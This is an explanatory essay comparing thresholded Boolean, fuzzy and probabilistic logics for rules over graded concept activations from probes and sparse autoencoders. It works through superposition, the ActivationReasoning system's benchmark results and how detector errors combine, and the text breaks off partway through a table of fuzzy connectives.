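# Which many-valued logic fits reasoning over graded concept activations in neural networks

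## Graded concept activations and what their values could mean

A concept activation is a number that researchers compute from a neural network's internal state and take to show how strongly a concept, such as "bridge", is present in what the network is processing. Interpretability research, which tries to explain in understandable terms what networks compute, now produces millions of these numbers. Some researchers have begun to write logical rules over them, such as "if 'bridge' and 'San Francisco' are both active, conclude 'Golden Gate Bridge'". They can use such rules to flag dangerous text or decide when to interfere with a model's output. The rules need a semantics that defines "and" and "implies" for statements that are neither plainly true nor plainly false. Classical logic has only two values, true and false. Many-valued logics generalize its basis "to any number of truth values"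 (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Many-Valued Logic*). There are several such logics, and probability theory offers another account. These accounts give different answers even in simple cases, and the choice between them depends first on what the numbers mean.

### From internal state to concept activation

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a long list of numbers for each token and passes the list through many layers, each of which computes a new list, before it predicts the next token. The list for one token at one layer is an internal state. Luo Lab's *How emotions affect LLMs* describes these lists as intermediate numbers that the model uses to compute its output text and, like most of the literature, calls them "activations". A concept activation is a single number labelled with a concept's name, whereas an internal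 state is a list of perhaps several thousand unlabelled numbers.

Researchers usually treat a network's internal state, a list of numbers, as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number, and assume that each concept corresponds to a direction in that space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) states this assumption exactly. If several features (the paper's term for the properties a network represents) are active with values x₁, x₂ and so on, the internal state is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where each W is the direction of one feature. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent single words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Under this assumption, one can measure a concept by how far the internal state points in its direction, using a dot product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and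 adds up the results.

A probe scores a network's internal state for one concept chosen in advance. To build one, a researcher usually collects texts with and without the concept, records the network's internal states as it processes them, and trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart. A linear classifier learns a direction and an offset. Its score is the dot product of the internal state and the direction, plus the offset, and a further function often maps this score to the range from 0 to 1. In *Emotions Where Art Thou*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) report that linear probes detect emotions well from the internal states of language models, and that the results carried over to eight datasets in five languages.

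Researchers can also find the direction without training a classifier. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which a character feels a given emotion. For each of 171 emotion words, it wrote twelve stories on each of 100 topics. They averaged the internal states over the stories for one emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions. They then removed from the result the directions along which internal states vary most in emotionally neutral text. This gives a vector for an emotion such as "afraid" or "calm", and the concept activation is the dot product of a new internal state with that vector.

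Both methods require someone to name the concept first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a small network with two halves, and its training task is to rewrite an internal state as a few active features out of a large dictionary. The first half, the encoder, computes for every feature i in the dictionary

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · h + bᵢ),

where h is the internal state and the weights wᵢ and the offset bᵢ come from training. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each fᵢ by a direction belonging to that feature, adds everything up, and so rebuilds an approximation of h. Training penalizes two things at once, the error of the rebuilt state and the total size of the activations, and the second penalty keeps most features at zero. People then look at the texts on which a feature is active and give it a name.

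In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on the commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's internal states. One feature responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Chinese, Greek and other languages, and to images of the bridge.

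A concept activation is a measurement made with a dictionary that someone built, and that dictionary should not be mistaken for the network's own list of concepts. According to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), if two features always occur together in the training data, no method that only tries to rebuild internal states can reliably separate them without further assumptions. The dictionary can also change between training runs. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied models in which a few huge values put almost all the variation of the internal states along one direction. In these models, on average 47 of the 50 features ranked most important had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. When they removed that direction before training, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 had a match,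 so the instability can be partly fixed.

Both kinds of instrument produce graded values rather than a yes or no. A dot product can take any value, and an SAE's encoder cuts off only the negative ones. The values have no natural upper limit, so putting them on a scale from 0 to 1 requires dividing them by something, such as the largest value observed. Even before that division, the scale of an SAE's activations is arbitrary, because halving every activation and doubling the length of every direction would reconstruct exactly the same states. Templeton and colleagues therefore multiply each activation by the length of its direction. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that model physical systems, fixes every length at 1 for the same reason.

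### Superposition

Graded values can also come from the way a network stores concepts. A space with d dimensions has at most d mutually orthogonal directions, and networks appear to represent many more concepts than that. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data and showed that they can store more features than they have dimensions, using non-orthogonal directions, as long as the features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active. This is called superposition, and it causes interference, in which the activity of one feature adds a false contribution to the readings of others.

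Two dimensions and three features are enough to show this. Three arrows of length 1, drawn from the same point and 120 degrees apart, can represent features A, B and C. The dot product of any two of these arrows is −0.5. Triangles are among the arrangements that Elhage and colleagues found in their trained networks. If each feature is either absent or active at strength 1, the dot products are as follows.

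| Features active | Reading of A | Reading of B | Reading of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first row is harmless because setting negative numbers to zero leaves A at 1 and the others at 0. In the second row, A and B are both fully present, but each has a reading of one half. In the third row, the arrows cancel, so the internal state is the same as if no concept were present.

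Other arrangements produce false positives. Axel Sorensen's *Toy Models of Superposition: Simplified by Hand*, an explanatory post, works through a case in which A and B are at right angles and C interferes with both. If C lies exactly halfway between them and only C is active, at strength 1, then A and B each read about 0.71 even though neither is present. Cutting off negative values does not remove these false readings.

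Leakage is less of a problem in real networks, for two reasons that Elhage and colleagues give. High-dimensional spaces have room for an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions, so each leak is small. Sparse features are also seldom active together, so states like those in the lower rows of the table are uncommon. But the second reason helps little with a rule about two concepts occurring together, because the rule is about exactly those states. An SAE can undo some of the mixing, but only approximately. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) note in *Towards Monosemanticity* that recovering the original sparse features exactly is, in general, computationally intractable.

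### Four readings of 0.7

Helff, Härle and colleagues (2025), in *ActivationReasoning*, built a system that applies logical rules to the SAE features of a language model. In their running example the dictionary has no entry for the Golden Gate Bridge, so they derive it from three entries that do exist: "bridge", "San Francisco" and "USA". Leave out "USA" to keep things short. Suppose that at some point in a text "bridge" has the value 0.7 and "San Francisco" the value 0.6, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and that the rule is

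bridge and San Francisco implies Golden Gate Bridge.

The rule can fail even in ordinary logic, since the Bay Bridge also ends in San Francisco. How strongly the two numbers support "Golden Gate Bridge" depends on what 0.7 means, and it could mean at least four things.

An activation's value might measure how much of something there is. For example, one tone can be louder than another even when both are clearly present. *PhysSAE* interprets SAE values this way, as the strength with which a direction is present at a given place and time. To test for intensity, one increases the quantity in the input while holding everything else fixed, and checks whether the value keeps rising well after the concept is clearly present. Sofroniew and colleagues ran an experiment close to this. They gave the model the sentence "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", varied X from safe to dangerous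 doses, and found that the activations of their emotion probes varied with the dose. Intensity is the natural interpretation, but a larger dose also makes it more likely that the situation is dangerous at all, so the experiment does not rule out the alternatives.

The value might instead measure how well the input fits a vague concept. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) defines vagueness as a single meaning with indeterminate boundaries. "Tall", for example, picks out one property, but there is no particular height at which a person becomes tall. Similarly, a paint sample can be only more or less reddish even when every fact about its colour is known. It would support this reading if further information about the sample left the value unchanged, and if the proportion of speakers who call a sample reddish rose and fell with the activation. Fit also differs from intensity, because making a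 clearly loud tone louder does not make "loud" fit it any better.

A third possibility is that 0.7 is the probability that a definite concept is present. For example, if a sentence begins with "Washington", the word either names a city or doesn't, but there isn't yet enough information to tell which. If the next words are "crossed the Delaware", the probability that the text names a city should drop to nearly 0, whereas a degree of fit for a fully described case would not need to change. Probabilities can also be tested statistically for calibration, which here means that about 70% of all tokens with the value 0.7 should name a city.

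*Relationship of fuzzy classifiers to statistical classifiers and neural classifiers* retells an example by the fuzzy-set researcher James Bezdek that shows why the difference between fit and probability can matter. A person dying of thirst finds two bottles. The first bottle's label gives its contents a membership of 0.9 in the class of drinkable, non-poisonous fluids. The second's gives a 90% probability of pure water and a 10% probability of poison. The first bottle turns out to hold swamp water, which is unpleasant but close to drinkable, and the second holds poison. Opening the bottles changes the probability of pure water to 0 but leaves the membership at 0.9.

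Finally, 0.7 might be a noisy measurement of a yes-or-no fact, such as whether a token is inside a quotation. The true value would be 1 or 0, and interference or a poor probe would have shifted the measurement. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) at least presupposes a yes-or-no fact, since it defines a concept as a characteristic that "may or may not be present" in an input. On this interpretation, a plot of many activations should show two clusters, one for tokens inside quotations and one for tokens outside. Changing the topic of the quoted passage should shift the values slightly, even if the quotation marks stay in place. Averaging several probes with independent errors should move the values back towards the centres of the clusters.

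A noisy measurement is not a probability, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose activations never exceed 0.4 for tokens outside a quotation and never fall below 0.6 for tokens inside one. A reading of 0.7 then means that the token is certainly inside a quotation, not that it has a 70% chance of being inside one. Where the two ranges overlap, Bayes' rule can turn a reading into a probability, but only if we know how activations are distributed in each group and how common quoted tokens are.

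The best evidence on a single feature comes from Bricken and colleagues, who studied a feature for Arabic script in a very small language model. Whether a character belongs to the Arabic script is a matter of definition, without vagueness or intensity, yet the feature's activations are graded. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 25% of the tokens on which the feature is barely active and 98% of those with an activation above 5. The activation therefore carries a good deal of information about the probability of Arabic script, and even a faint activation multiplies that probability by almost 200. But an activation of 5 is not itself a probability, and the 98% could only be found by counting tokens.

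The same feature can also be zero when the concept is present. In five of the examples that Bricken and colleagues drew at random, it did not respond to the Arabic prefix "al-", and a different Arabic-script feature was active in exactly those places.

Such a count is hard to make for most features, because there is no simple test for whether the concept is present. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus, another model, grade how well the texts that activate a feature match its description. The match was good for strong activations and worsened as they weakened. They list several possible causes. Activation strength might represent confidence that the concept is present. The feature might respond fully to central examples and weakly to related ones, as when the Golden Gate Bridge feature is slightly active on other San Francisco landmarks. The SAE might separate features imperfectly,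 or features that are not orthogonal might interfere with one another. These causes correspond roughly to probability, fit and noise, and Templeton and colleagues do not choose between them. Fit is harder to interpret as a degree of truth, because another landmark may resemble the Golden Gate Bridge, but it is hard to accept that it *is* the Golden Gate Bridge to degree 0.2. Templeton and colleagues also observed that rounding very small activations to zero can make features more specific while barely worsening the reconstruction, which suggests that the smallest activations are mostly noise. They add that the human description of a feature may be slightly wrong, a problem that no choice of logic would fix.

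The two numbers in the running example may also be of different kinds. "Bridge" at 0.7 could describe a gangway, which is a borderline bridge, or a sentence that might be about the card game. "San Francisco" is a far less vague concept, so 0.6 for it looks more like uncertainty or noise. A rule that joins the two may therefore combine a degree of fit with a probability. The design of Helff and colleagues allows such mixtures. A concept tied to one SAE feature receives that feature's raw value, while a concept defined by a small decision tree receives what they call a probability of concept presence, and both go into the same table of activations.

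### What a logic has to supply

A semantics for such rules needs a set of truth values, connectives (operations for "and", "or", "not" and "implies"), and a rule for what follows from what. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a many-valued logic usually handles the last of these by marking some values as "designated", which means they play the role that "true" plays in classical logic.

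According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic*, the standard fuzzy logics designate only the value 1, and a conclusion follows from some premises if it is totally true whenever they are. The step from "bridge", "San Francisco" and the rule to "Golden Gate Bridge" is valid in this sense, but it guarantees nothing when "bridge" has the value 0.7. Fagin, Riegel and Gray (2020) address this in *Foundations of Reasoning with Uncertainty via Real-valued Logics* by reasoning about the values themselves. A sentence in their system states that the combination of values of several formulas belongs to a certain set, and their proof rules derive exactly what such sentences imply about the values of other formulas.

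A more basic difficulty with connectives is that fuzzy logics are truth-functional, meaning that the value of a compound depends only on the values of its parts, while probabilities are not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Fuzzy Logic* gives the example of sunshine at noon tomorrow and rain at midnight. The two separate probabilities do not fix the probability of both together, because the events may be connected. The note concludes that degrees of truth cannot be probabilities or degrees of belief. Fagin and colleagues say that the values in their framework may stand for probabilities, subjective beliefs, network activations or fuzzy memberships, yet they too compute each compound from the values of its parts. The encyclopedia is right, because although one can write probabilities into a truth-functional system, the value it computes for "bridge and San Francisco" will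 not in general be the probability of the two together.

Three families of logic are candidates for reasoning over graded concept activations. Thresholded Boolean logic turns every activation into true or false, according to whether it exceeds a chosen threshold, and then applies classical logic. The t-norm fuzzy logics, named after the functions they use for "and", keep the graded values and compute the degree of a compound from the degrees of its parts. Probabilistic logic treats each value as the probability that a fact is true, so it must also account for how often the facts occur together. Helff and colleagues use thresholded Boolean logic, so an activation of 0.9 for "bridge" enters their rule engine simply as "bridge".

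## Turning activations into true-or-false propositions

In thresholded Boolean logic, the proposition that a concept is present is true if the activation reaches that concept's threshold, and false otherwise. The connectives are classical. "A and B" is true if both parts are true, "A or B" if at least one is, and "not A" if A is false. "A implies B" is false only when A is true and B is false.

In the running example, "bridge" has the value 0.7 and "San Francisco" has the value 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, both propositions are true and the rule yields "Golden Gate Bridge". With a threshold of 0.65, "San Francisco" becomes false and the rule yields nothing, although the network's internal state is the same.

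| Threshold | bridge | San Francisco | bridge and San Francisco | bridge or San Francisco | not San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | true | true | true | true | false |
| 0.65 | true | false | false | true | true |
| 0.75 | false | false | false | false | true |

The conjunction is true for every common threshold up to 0.6, the lower of the two values, and the disjunction is true for every threshold up to 0.7, the higher one. At 0.65 the implication is still true because its condition is false, but it can no longer be used to infer whether the Golden Gate Bridge concept is present. A program that treats every concept it has not derived as absent is therefore making an assumption that does not follow from the logic.

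A threshold discards most of the information in an activation. With a threshold of 0.65, activations of 0.66 and 0.99 both count as true, while 0.64 counts as false. But thresholding also removes small false readings caused by interference, and it lets the logic work without a common scale, because multiplying a feature's activations and its threshold by ten changes no truth values. Helff and colleagues used a threshold of 1.45 in one experiment and 14 in another, with different models, and the same rule engine could work with both.

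### Where to put the threshold

The simplest threshold is zero. The encoder's ReLU function, max(0, x), already sets negative scores to zero, so one can count a feature as present whenever its activation is positive. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes what such propositions can express. The internal states that activate one ReLU feature all lie on one side of a flat boundary, in a region called a half-space. A conjunction of several features picks out the overlap of their half-spaces, which is always convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

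A conjunction of finitely many features can therefore match a concept exactly only if no counterexample lies in the convex hull of the concept's examples, the smallest convex region that contains them all. Counterexamples also must not come arbitrarily close to this region. If states for other topics lie in the middle of the "bridge" states, no conjunction of features can separate them. Changing a threshold doesn't help, because it moves a boundary without bending it, but rules with "or" and "not" can describe regions that are not convex. Zhang and colleagues also show that adding a feature to a conjunction can only shrink its region, which may remove true positives as well as false ones.

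A threshold of zero is often too low in practice. For the Arabic-script feature that Bricken and colleagues studied, three quarters of the tokens with the weakest activations were not Arabic. In some SAEs, called Top-K, whether a feature scores above zero also depends on the other features, because these SAEs keep only the k highest scores at each token and set the rest to zero. "San Francisco" could then become false merely because the text mentions many other things.

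A JumpReLU sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a separate threshold for each feature. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) uses these thresholds to divide inactive features into those whose direction is roughly at right angles to the internal state and those with a clearly negative score. Classical negation treats both as absent. For SAEs without learned thresholds, the paper uses an angular tolerance of 0.1 instead, a choice it describes as pragmatic.

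Another approach sets the threshold from the distribution of a feature's activations. *ConceptGuard* (2025), a study of safeguards against prompts that try to get around a model's safety training, tests three versions: a fixed quantile (such as the 90th, 95th or 99th percentile), the mean plus some multiple of the standard deviation, and the highest activation observed. None of them needs labelled examples. But a quantile fixes how often a concept counts as present, regardless of how often it actually occurs. If the threshold marks the top 0.5% of tokens, at least four out of five marked tokens are false positives for a concept that occurs in 0.1% of tokens, while at least nine out of ten occurrences are missed for a concept that occurs in 5%.

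With labels, one can choose the threshold by its errors. Helff and colleagues choose the τ that maximizes balanced accuracy,

½ (TPR(τ) + TNR(τ)).

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of tokens with the concept whose activation reaches the threshold τ, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of tokens without the concept whose activation stays below τ. In one test, choosing τ automatically worked as well as setting it by hand (93.6% accuracy versus 93.5%).

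Balanced accuracy gives the two groups equal weight, whatever their sizes. If one token in a hundred has the concept, one miss lowers the score as much as 99 false alarms. A threshold with a TPR and a TNR of 95% has an excellent balanced accuracy of 95%, yet only about 16% of the tokens it marks would have the concept. Such a threshold may suit a detector of dangerous text, where misses are harmful, but it is a poor basis for a rule that assumes every marked token has the concept.

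All these methods assume that a good threshold exists. Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) found in *The SuperActivator Mechanism* that there often isn't one for single tokens. They compared the activations of tokens that people had labelled as belonging to a concept, such as joy in a text or a car in an image, with those of tokens from samples without the concept. In one image dataset, even at the best layer, only about 40% of a concept's tokens scored above the 98th percentile of tokens from samples without it. But most images that contained the concept had at least one token above that mark.

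Goldberg and colleagues therefore set a high threshold and check whether any token in the image or text reaches it. They measured detection by the F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases found. On a set of everyday photographs, their method scored 0.83, compared with 0.67 for averaging over all tokens and 0.69 for prompting the model directly. Detection got worse when they lowered the threshold to admit more than the strongest 5–10% of the concept's own tokens. This is good evidence for applying thresholds to whole passages rather than trusting the truth value of a single token. A rule about "bridge" and "San Francisco" also needs whole passages, because the two concepts will seldom peak at the same word.

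### Formulas that describe a neuron

Before SAEs became common, researchers combined thresholds with logical formulas in the opposite direction, taking an existing part of a network and searching for the formula that best described it. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) did this for single neurons, the units whose outputs make up an internal state. In an image network, a neuron has a value at every position of the image. Mu and Andreas set each neuron's threshold so that only 0.5% of all positions exceeded it, which produced a binary mask marking where the neuron counts as active. The images came with similar hand-drawn masks for more than a thousand concepts, such as "water" or "blue".

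Mu and Andreas compared a formula's mask with the neuron's mask using intersection over union, the number of positions in both masks divided by the number in at least one. If a neuron's mask has 100 positions and a formula's has 150, and they share 50, the score is 50/200 = 0.25. There are too many formulas to try them all, so they used beam search, which keeps the ten best formulas found so far, extends each by one concept with "and", "or" or "and not", and again keeps the best ten.

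One neuron whose best single label was "bullring" responded to sports fields other than football fields. Its score rose from 0.05 with one concept to 0.17 with ten. Allowing ten concepts raised the average score from 0.059 to 0.099. Even then, the region a typical formula picks out and the region where its neuron is active overlap in only about a tenth of their combined area. Mu and Andreas also inspected 128 neurons by hand. They judged that 69% had learned some meaningful combination of concepts and that 31% were polysemantic, meaning they responded to unrelated things.

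That last result depends on the threshold. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) divided each neuron's nonzero activations into five ranges and searched for a formula for each range. In the lowest range, 93% of neurons got generic formulas such as "black or blue or grey", which the method also produces for untrained networks. Higher ranges often matched more specific objects, but one neuron matched windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. When La Rosa and colleagues counted a neuron as polysemantic if its ranges had unrelated formulas, the share of polysemantic neurons rose from 31% to about 85%, based on a manual judgement that they call subjective.

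A single threshold counts every activation above it as "true", so "true" can cover several unrelated concepts. A fuzzy logic assumes that a higher value means more of the same thing, but in a neuron like the one above, it may mean something else entirely. The finding is therefore not an argument for computing with the grades instead.

Beam search can discard a formula early that would have led to the best one. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2026) introduces a search that always finds the best formula of a given length. In images where concepts overlap, beam search returned a different formula than this search did for 9%, 23% or 39% of neurons, depending on the network. The gain in fit was small. In the first network, the average score of the affected neurons rose from 0.073 to 0.077.

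The more serious problem is that different formulas can fit the data equally well. For one neuron, beam search returned "(ball pit or flower) and not dining room", while the optimal search returned "(flower and not dining room) or ball pit". The two differ only when a ball pit is in a dining room, and the dataset has no such image. The data therefore can't show which formula is the right rule for new images.

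### ActivationReasoning

At the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, Helff and colleagues presented ActivationReasoning, a system that turns activations into formulas and uses those to produce answers. It can represent a concept in three ways. A single-feature concept uses the SAE feature whose average activation differs most between tokens with and without the concept. A multi-feature concept uses a weighted average of several features with the largest differences. A relational concept is a small decision tree that compares different features with different thresholds. The tree can express, for example, that hate speech requires both slurs and stereotypes, outside an educational context.

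The system subtracts each concept's threshold from its activation and sets negative results to zero. It does this for each token and for the whole passage, by default using the average over all tokens. Each concept with a positive result enters the rule engine as a true proposition. Goldberg and colleagues found that averaging worked less well than looking for a few strong tokens, though they used linear classifiers rather than SAE features.

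The rule engine uses forward chaining. It applies every rule whose conditions are true, adds the conclusions to the list of true propositions, and repeats until nothing new appears. In one problem from PrOntoQA, a benchmark of deductions with invented words, Alex is a lempus, every lempus is a vumpus, every vumpus is a shumpus, every shumpus is an impus, every impus is a zumpus, and no zumpus is fast. The engine adds that Alex is a vumpus, then that Alex is a shumpus, and so on until it concludes that Alex is not fast. The system then adds a vector to the language model's internal state to steer it towards the answer "True" or "False".

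In Rail2Country, a benchmark by Helff and colleagues, the model reads a description of a train whose carriages have the colours of a national flag and has to name the country. One version states the colours, and the other uses similes such as "like a tomato". ProverQA contains puzzles in more natural language, and each answer is true, false or uncertain. The table gives accuracy in per cent, rounded to whole numbers. "Voting" means the model reasons in words four times and its most frequent answer is taken as final.

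| System | PrOntoQA: 1 / 3 / 5 steps | Rail2Country: stated / similes | ProverQA: easy / medium / hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51 / 51 / 50 | 41 / 30 | 44 / 34 / 37 |
| with structured rules | 49 / 48 / 51 | 47 / 30 | 50 / 54 / 48 |
| with voting | 92 / 83 / 71 | 91 / 84 | 75 / 64 / 43 |
| with ActivationReasoning | 95 / 96 / 95 | 75 / 63 | 93 / 91 / 71 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 49 / 48 / 48 | 35 / 26 | 39 / 30 / 26 |
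| with structured rules | 49 / 48 / 48 | 62 / 55 | 36 / 42 / 34 |
| with voting | 97 / 77 / 60 | 82 / 82 | 81 / 67 / 50 |
| with ActivationReasoning | 94 / 94 / 94 | 94 / 86 | 94 / 91 / 70 |
| GPT-4o | 97 / 74 / 66 | 83 / 69 | 81 / 65 / 46 |

These are small or older models, so the figures are useful for comparing methods but do not show what current models can do. The gains over the plain models are large. Voting did better than ActivationReasoning for Llama on Rail2Country, but it generated about 11 million tokens, compared with roughly 2,000 for ActivationReasoning.

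However, the comparison on the reasoning tasks is uneven, because ActivationReasoning received the rules already parsed into logical form, while the plain models had to take them from the text. Its steady accuracy from one step to five is therefore unsurprising, since forward chaining makes no mistakes however long the chain is. As a control, Helff and colleagues gave the same structured rules to instruction-tuned versions of the models. The rules did not help on PrOntoQA, where both models scored no better than guessing, although Llama had scored up to 71% with ordinary text.

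So the advantage does not come from the format of the rules alone. But the control cannot show that activations are a good source of propositions, because the model given the rules is bad at applying them. A better test would pair the same rule engine with a detector that works on the plain text. On PrOntoQA, a search for the word "lempus" might work as well as detecting the concept from activations. Helff and colleagues report no such test.

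Rail2Country with similes gives better evidence for the activations, because searching the text for "red" will not find a colour described by comparison to a tomato. An ordinary SAE reading detected none of these colours, while the multi-feature concepts detected 93% of them in Llama and 91% in Gemma, although the rate in Gemma was only 12% for "like a banana". When the text stated the colours, detection was perfect in both models, yet the final accuracy was 75% and 94%, so those errors must arise after detection. They may come from steering or from the rules themselves, since a plain conjunction ignores the order of the colours.

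The BeaverTails test is closer to practical use. It has real texts in 14 categories of harmful content and one rule per category, such as "terrorism implies unsafe". The baseline, which picks the most active SAE feature for each category, reached a balanced accuracy of 57.9%, where guessing gives 50%. Single-feature concepts reached 73.4%, multi-feature concepts 79.2% and decision trees 83.0%. For terrorism, a single feature reached only 52.2%, while the tree reached 86.0%. The rules are trivial here, so most of the useful logic is in the trees, which use several thresholds where the other representations use one. No method did well on misinformation, and Helff and colleagues suspect that the SAE has no suitable feature for it.

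Helff and colleagues' results for Gemma on PrOntoQA make it hard to accept their description of the system as stable across a broad range of settings. Accuracy on one-step problems was 94% with seven features per concept, 59% with five and 38% with three. It fell to 33% when they halved the steering strength.

### How detector errors combine

A Boolean rule that joins concepts with "and" misses a passage if any one of its detectors does. Suppose a rule needs "bridge", "San Francisco" and "USA", each detector finds its concept in 95% of the passages where it is present, and the misses are independent. All three detectors then succeed in 0.95³, or 86%, of the passages that contain all three concepts. With ten concepts, the figure drops to 60%. For the three-concept rule to reach 95%, each detector would have to succeed 98.3% of the time. If the misses are not independent, the figure for three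 95% detectors lies between 85%, when the misses never coincide, and 95%, when they always do.

Combining detectors with "and" makes false alarms rarer, but only slightly when a passage contains all but one of the concepts. Suppose that each detector also gives a false alarm in 5% of the passages without its concept. If a passage contains none of the three concepts, the chance that all three detectors respond is 1 in 8,000. But a passage about a restaurant in San Francisco contains two of the three, so the rule wrongly applies with a probability of 0.95² × 0.05, or about 4.5%, compared with 5% for the "bridge" detector alone.

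Under "or", by contrast, misses matter less because another detector may still respond, but false alarms add up. The BeaverTails rules make "unsafe" a disjunction of 14 categories. If 14 independent detectors each had a false-alarm rate of 5%, a harmless text would set off at least one 51% of the time. Goldberg and colleagues ask whether any token reaches the threshold, which is also a disjunction, with one part per token. If 2% of unrelated tokens exceed the threshold independently, a passage of 50 tokens has a 64% chance of a false alarm. Tokens in one passage are not independent, but the calculation shows why such a threshold has to be very high.

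Negating a proposition turns its false negatives into false positives, and vice versa. For example, if the Arabic-script feature fails to activate on the prefix "al-", the proposition "not Arabic" becomes true, and any rule that requires it applies by mistake.

The best threshold for a concept on its own can therefore be wrong in a formula, because long conjunctions need low thresholds and long disjunctions need high ones. But if "San Francisco" has a threshold of 0.5 in one rule and 0.65 in another, the same passage can make it true in the first and false in the second. Classical logic can handle this only if the rules treat "San Francisco at 0.5 or more" and "San Francisco at 0.65 or more" as two propositions, the second of which implies the first. With enough such propositions, a Boolean system can approximate a graded value to any precision, but its rules become longer.

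### What yes-or-no values leave out

Experiments can test how much information a network's graded values contain beyond presence and absence. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders and related networks whose features can only be 0 or 1. They suspected that the exact strength of ordinary features hides information that nobody can interpret. To score a feature, they had a language model describe it and then predict from that description where the feature was active.

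In a very small language model, binary features scored as well as or better than graded ones when every feature counted equally, but often scored worse when features were weighted by how often they were active. No graded feature was active on more than 10% of tokens, but some binary features were active very often, one of them on more than half of all tokens, and these were hard to interpret. Quirke and colleagues suggest that information once stored in weak activations had moved into these very active features.

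A larger model gave a different result. On a test of whether a highlighted word activates the feature, the binary score was 0.88 and the graded score was 0.78 before weighting. After weighting, they were 0.80 and 0.66. This result came from a single training run, so it weakens the negative finding but doesn't overturn it.

The binary versions rebuilt internal states less accurately, and when Quirke and colleagues inserted them into the small language model, it predicted the next token less well. But in sparse probing, which tests whether a few features suffice to classify texts by concept, binary features did better at three of the four layers tested (66.9 against 60.3 at one of them) and worse at the first layer. Quirke and colleagues do not recommend binary features for most purposes, and they add that some concepts are probably best expressed by continuous values and others by discrete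 ones.

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, used a different training method and lost less. At one layer, their binary autoencoder had 5,464 active features, compared with 3,417 for a Top-K SAE, and only slightly higher reconstruction error. Its features were less interpretable on average (0.36 compared with 0.44). Cho and colleagues think the autoencoder splits continuous attributes, such as colour values, into several binary features. Combining four binary digits into one value with 16 levels reduced the reconstruction error by 40% and the number of active features by almost half.

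Both studies trained networks to be binary, which is different from applying a threshold to an existing SAE. The loss in reconstruction matters more for putting the result back into the model than for just finding out whether a text is about a bridge. For the second purpose, the sparse probing results suggest that yes-or-no values can be enough.

### Vague concepts and audits

One objection is that any threshold for a vague concept is arbitrary. Nothing about gangways justifies counting one as a bridge at exactly 0.65. With that threshold, gangways with activations of 0.64 and 0.66 get opposite truth values, and a long chain of rules can turn this small difference into a completely different conclusion.

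The usual reply is that a system that blocks a text or lets it through has to make a yes-or-no decision anyway, so a fuzzy logic only postpones the threshold until after it has combined the values. People can audit an early threshold by writing it down and measuring its errors on labelled examples, and they can change it without retraining the model. When a rule gives a wrong answer, they can also see which proposition was false. In the running example, they can report that the conclusion holds for every common threshold up to 0.6, which is more informative than the result at 0.5 alone.

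This is a strong reply for concepts with clear boundaries, such as Arabic script, where the threshold only has to compensate for a poor detector. It is weaker for vague concepts, because the audit needs labels, and whoever labelled the gangways has already chosen a cutoff. The measured errors reflect only how well the threshold reproduces that cutoff. If several people label the same examples, an auditor can at least find the range of activations where they disagree and count how many conclusions change as the threshold moves within it.

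## Fuzzy conjunction, disjunction and negation

A fuzzy logic needs no cutoff for gangways. "Bridge" keeps its value of 0.7, "San Francisco" keeps its 0.6, and the logic computes a degree of truth for "bridge and San Francisco" from these two numbers. The function it uses is a t-norm, which takes two values between 0 and 1 and returns a third. A t-norm T has to meet four conditions:

- T(a, b) = T(b, a), so the order of the parts does not matter (T is commutative).
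- T(a, T(b, c)) = T(T(a, b), c), so a conjunction of many parts needs no brackets (T is associative).
- Raising a or b never lowers T(a, b) (T is non-decreasing).
- T(a, 1) = a, so adding a completely true part changes nothing (1 is the neutral element).

A conjunction is therefore never truer than its weakest part, because T(a, b) is at most T(a, 1), which is a, and for the same reason at most b. In the running example, the conditions allow any value from 0 to 0.6. Most work uses the Gödel, product or Łukasiewicz t-norm, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one can build every continuous t-norm from these three.

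Each t-norm T has a matching disjunction. By De Morgan's law, "A or B" means the same as "not (not A and not B)". With 1 − a as the negation of a, the disjunction of a and b is 1 − T(1 − a, 1 − b).

| | Gödel | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | min(a, b) | ab | max(0, a + b − 1) |
| a or b | max(a, b) | a + b − ab | min(1, a + b) |
| bridge and San Francisco | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.3 |
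| bridge or San Francisco | 0.7 | 0.88 | 1 |

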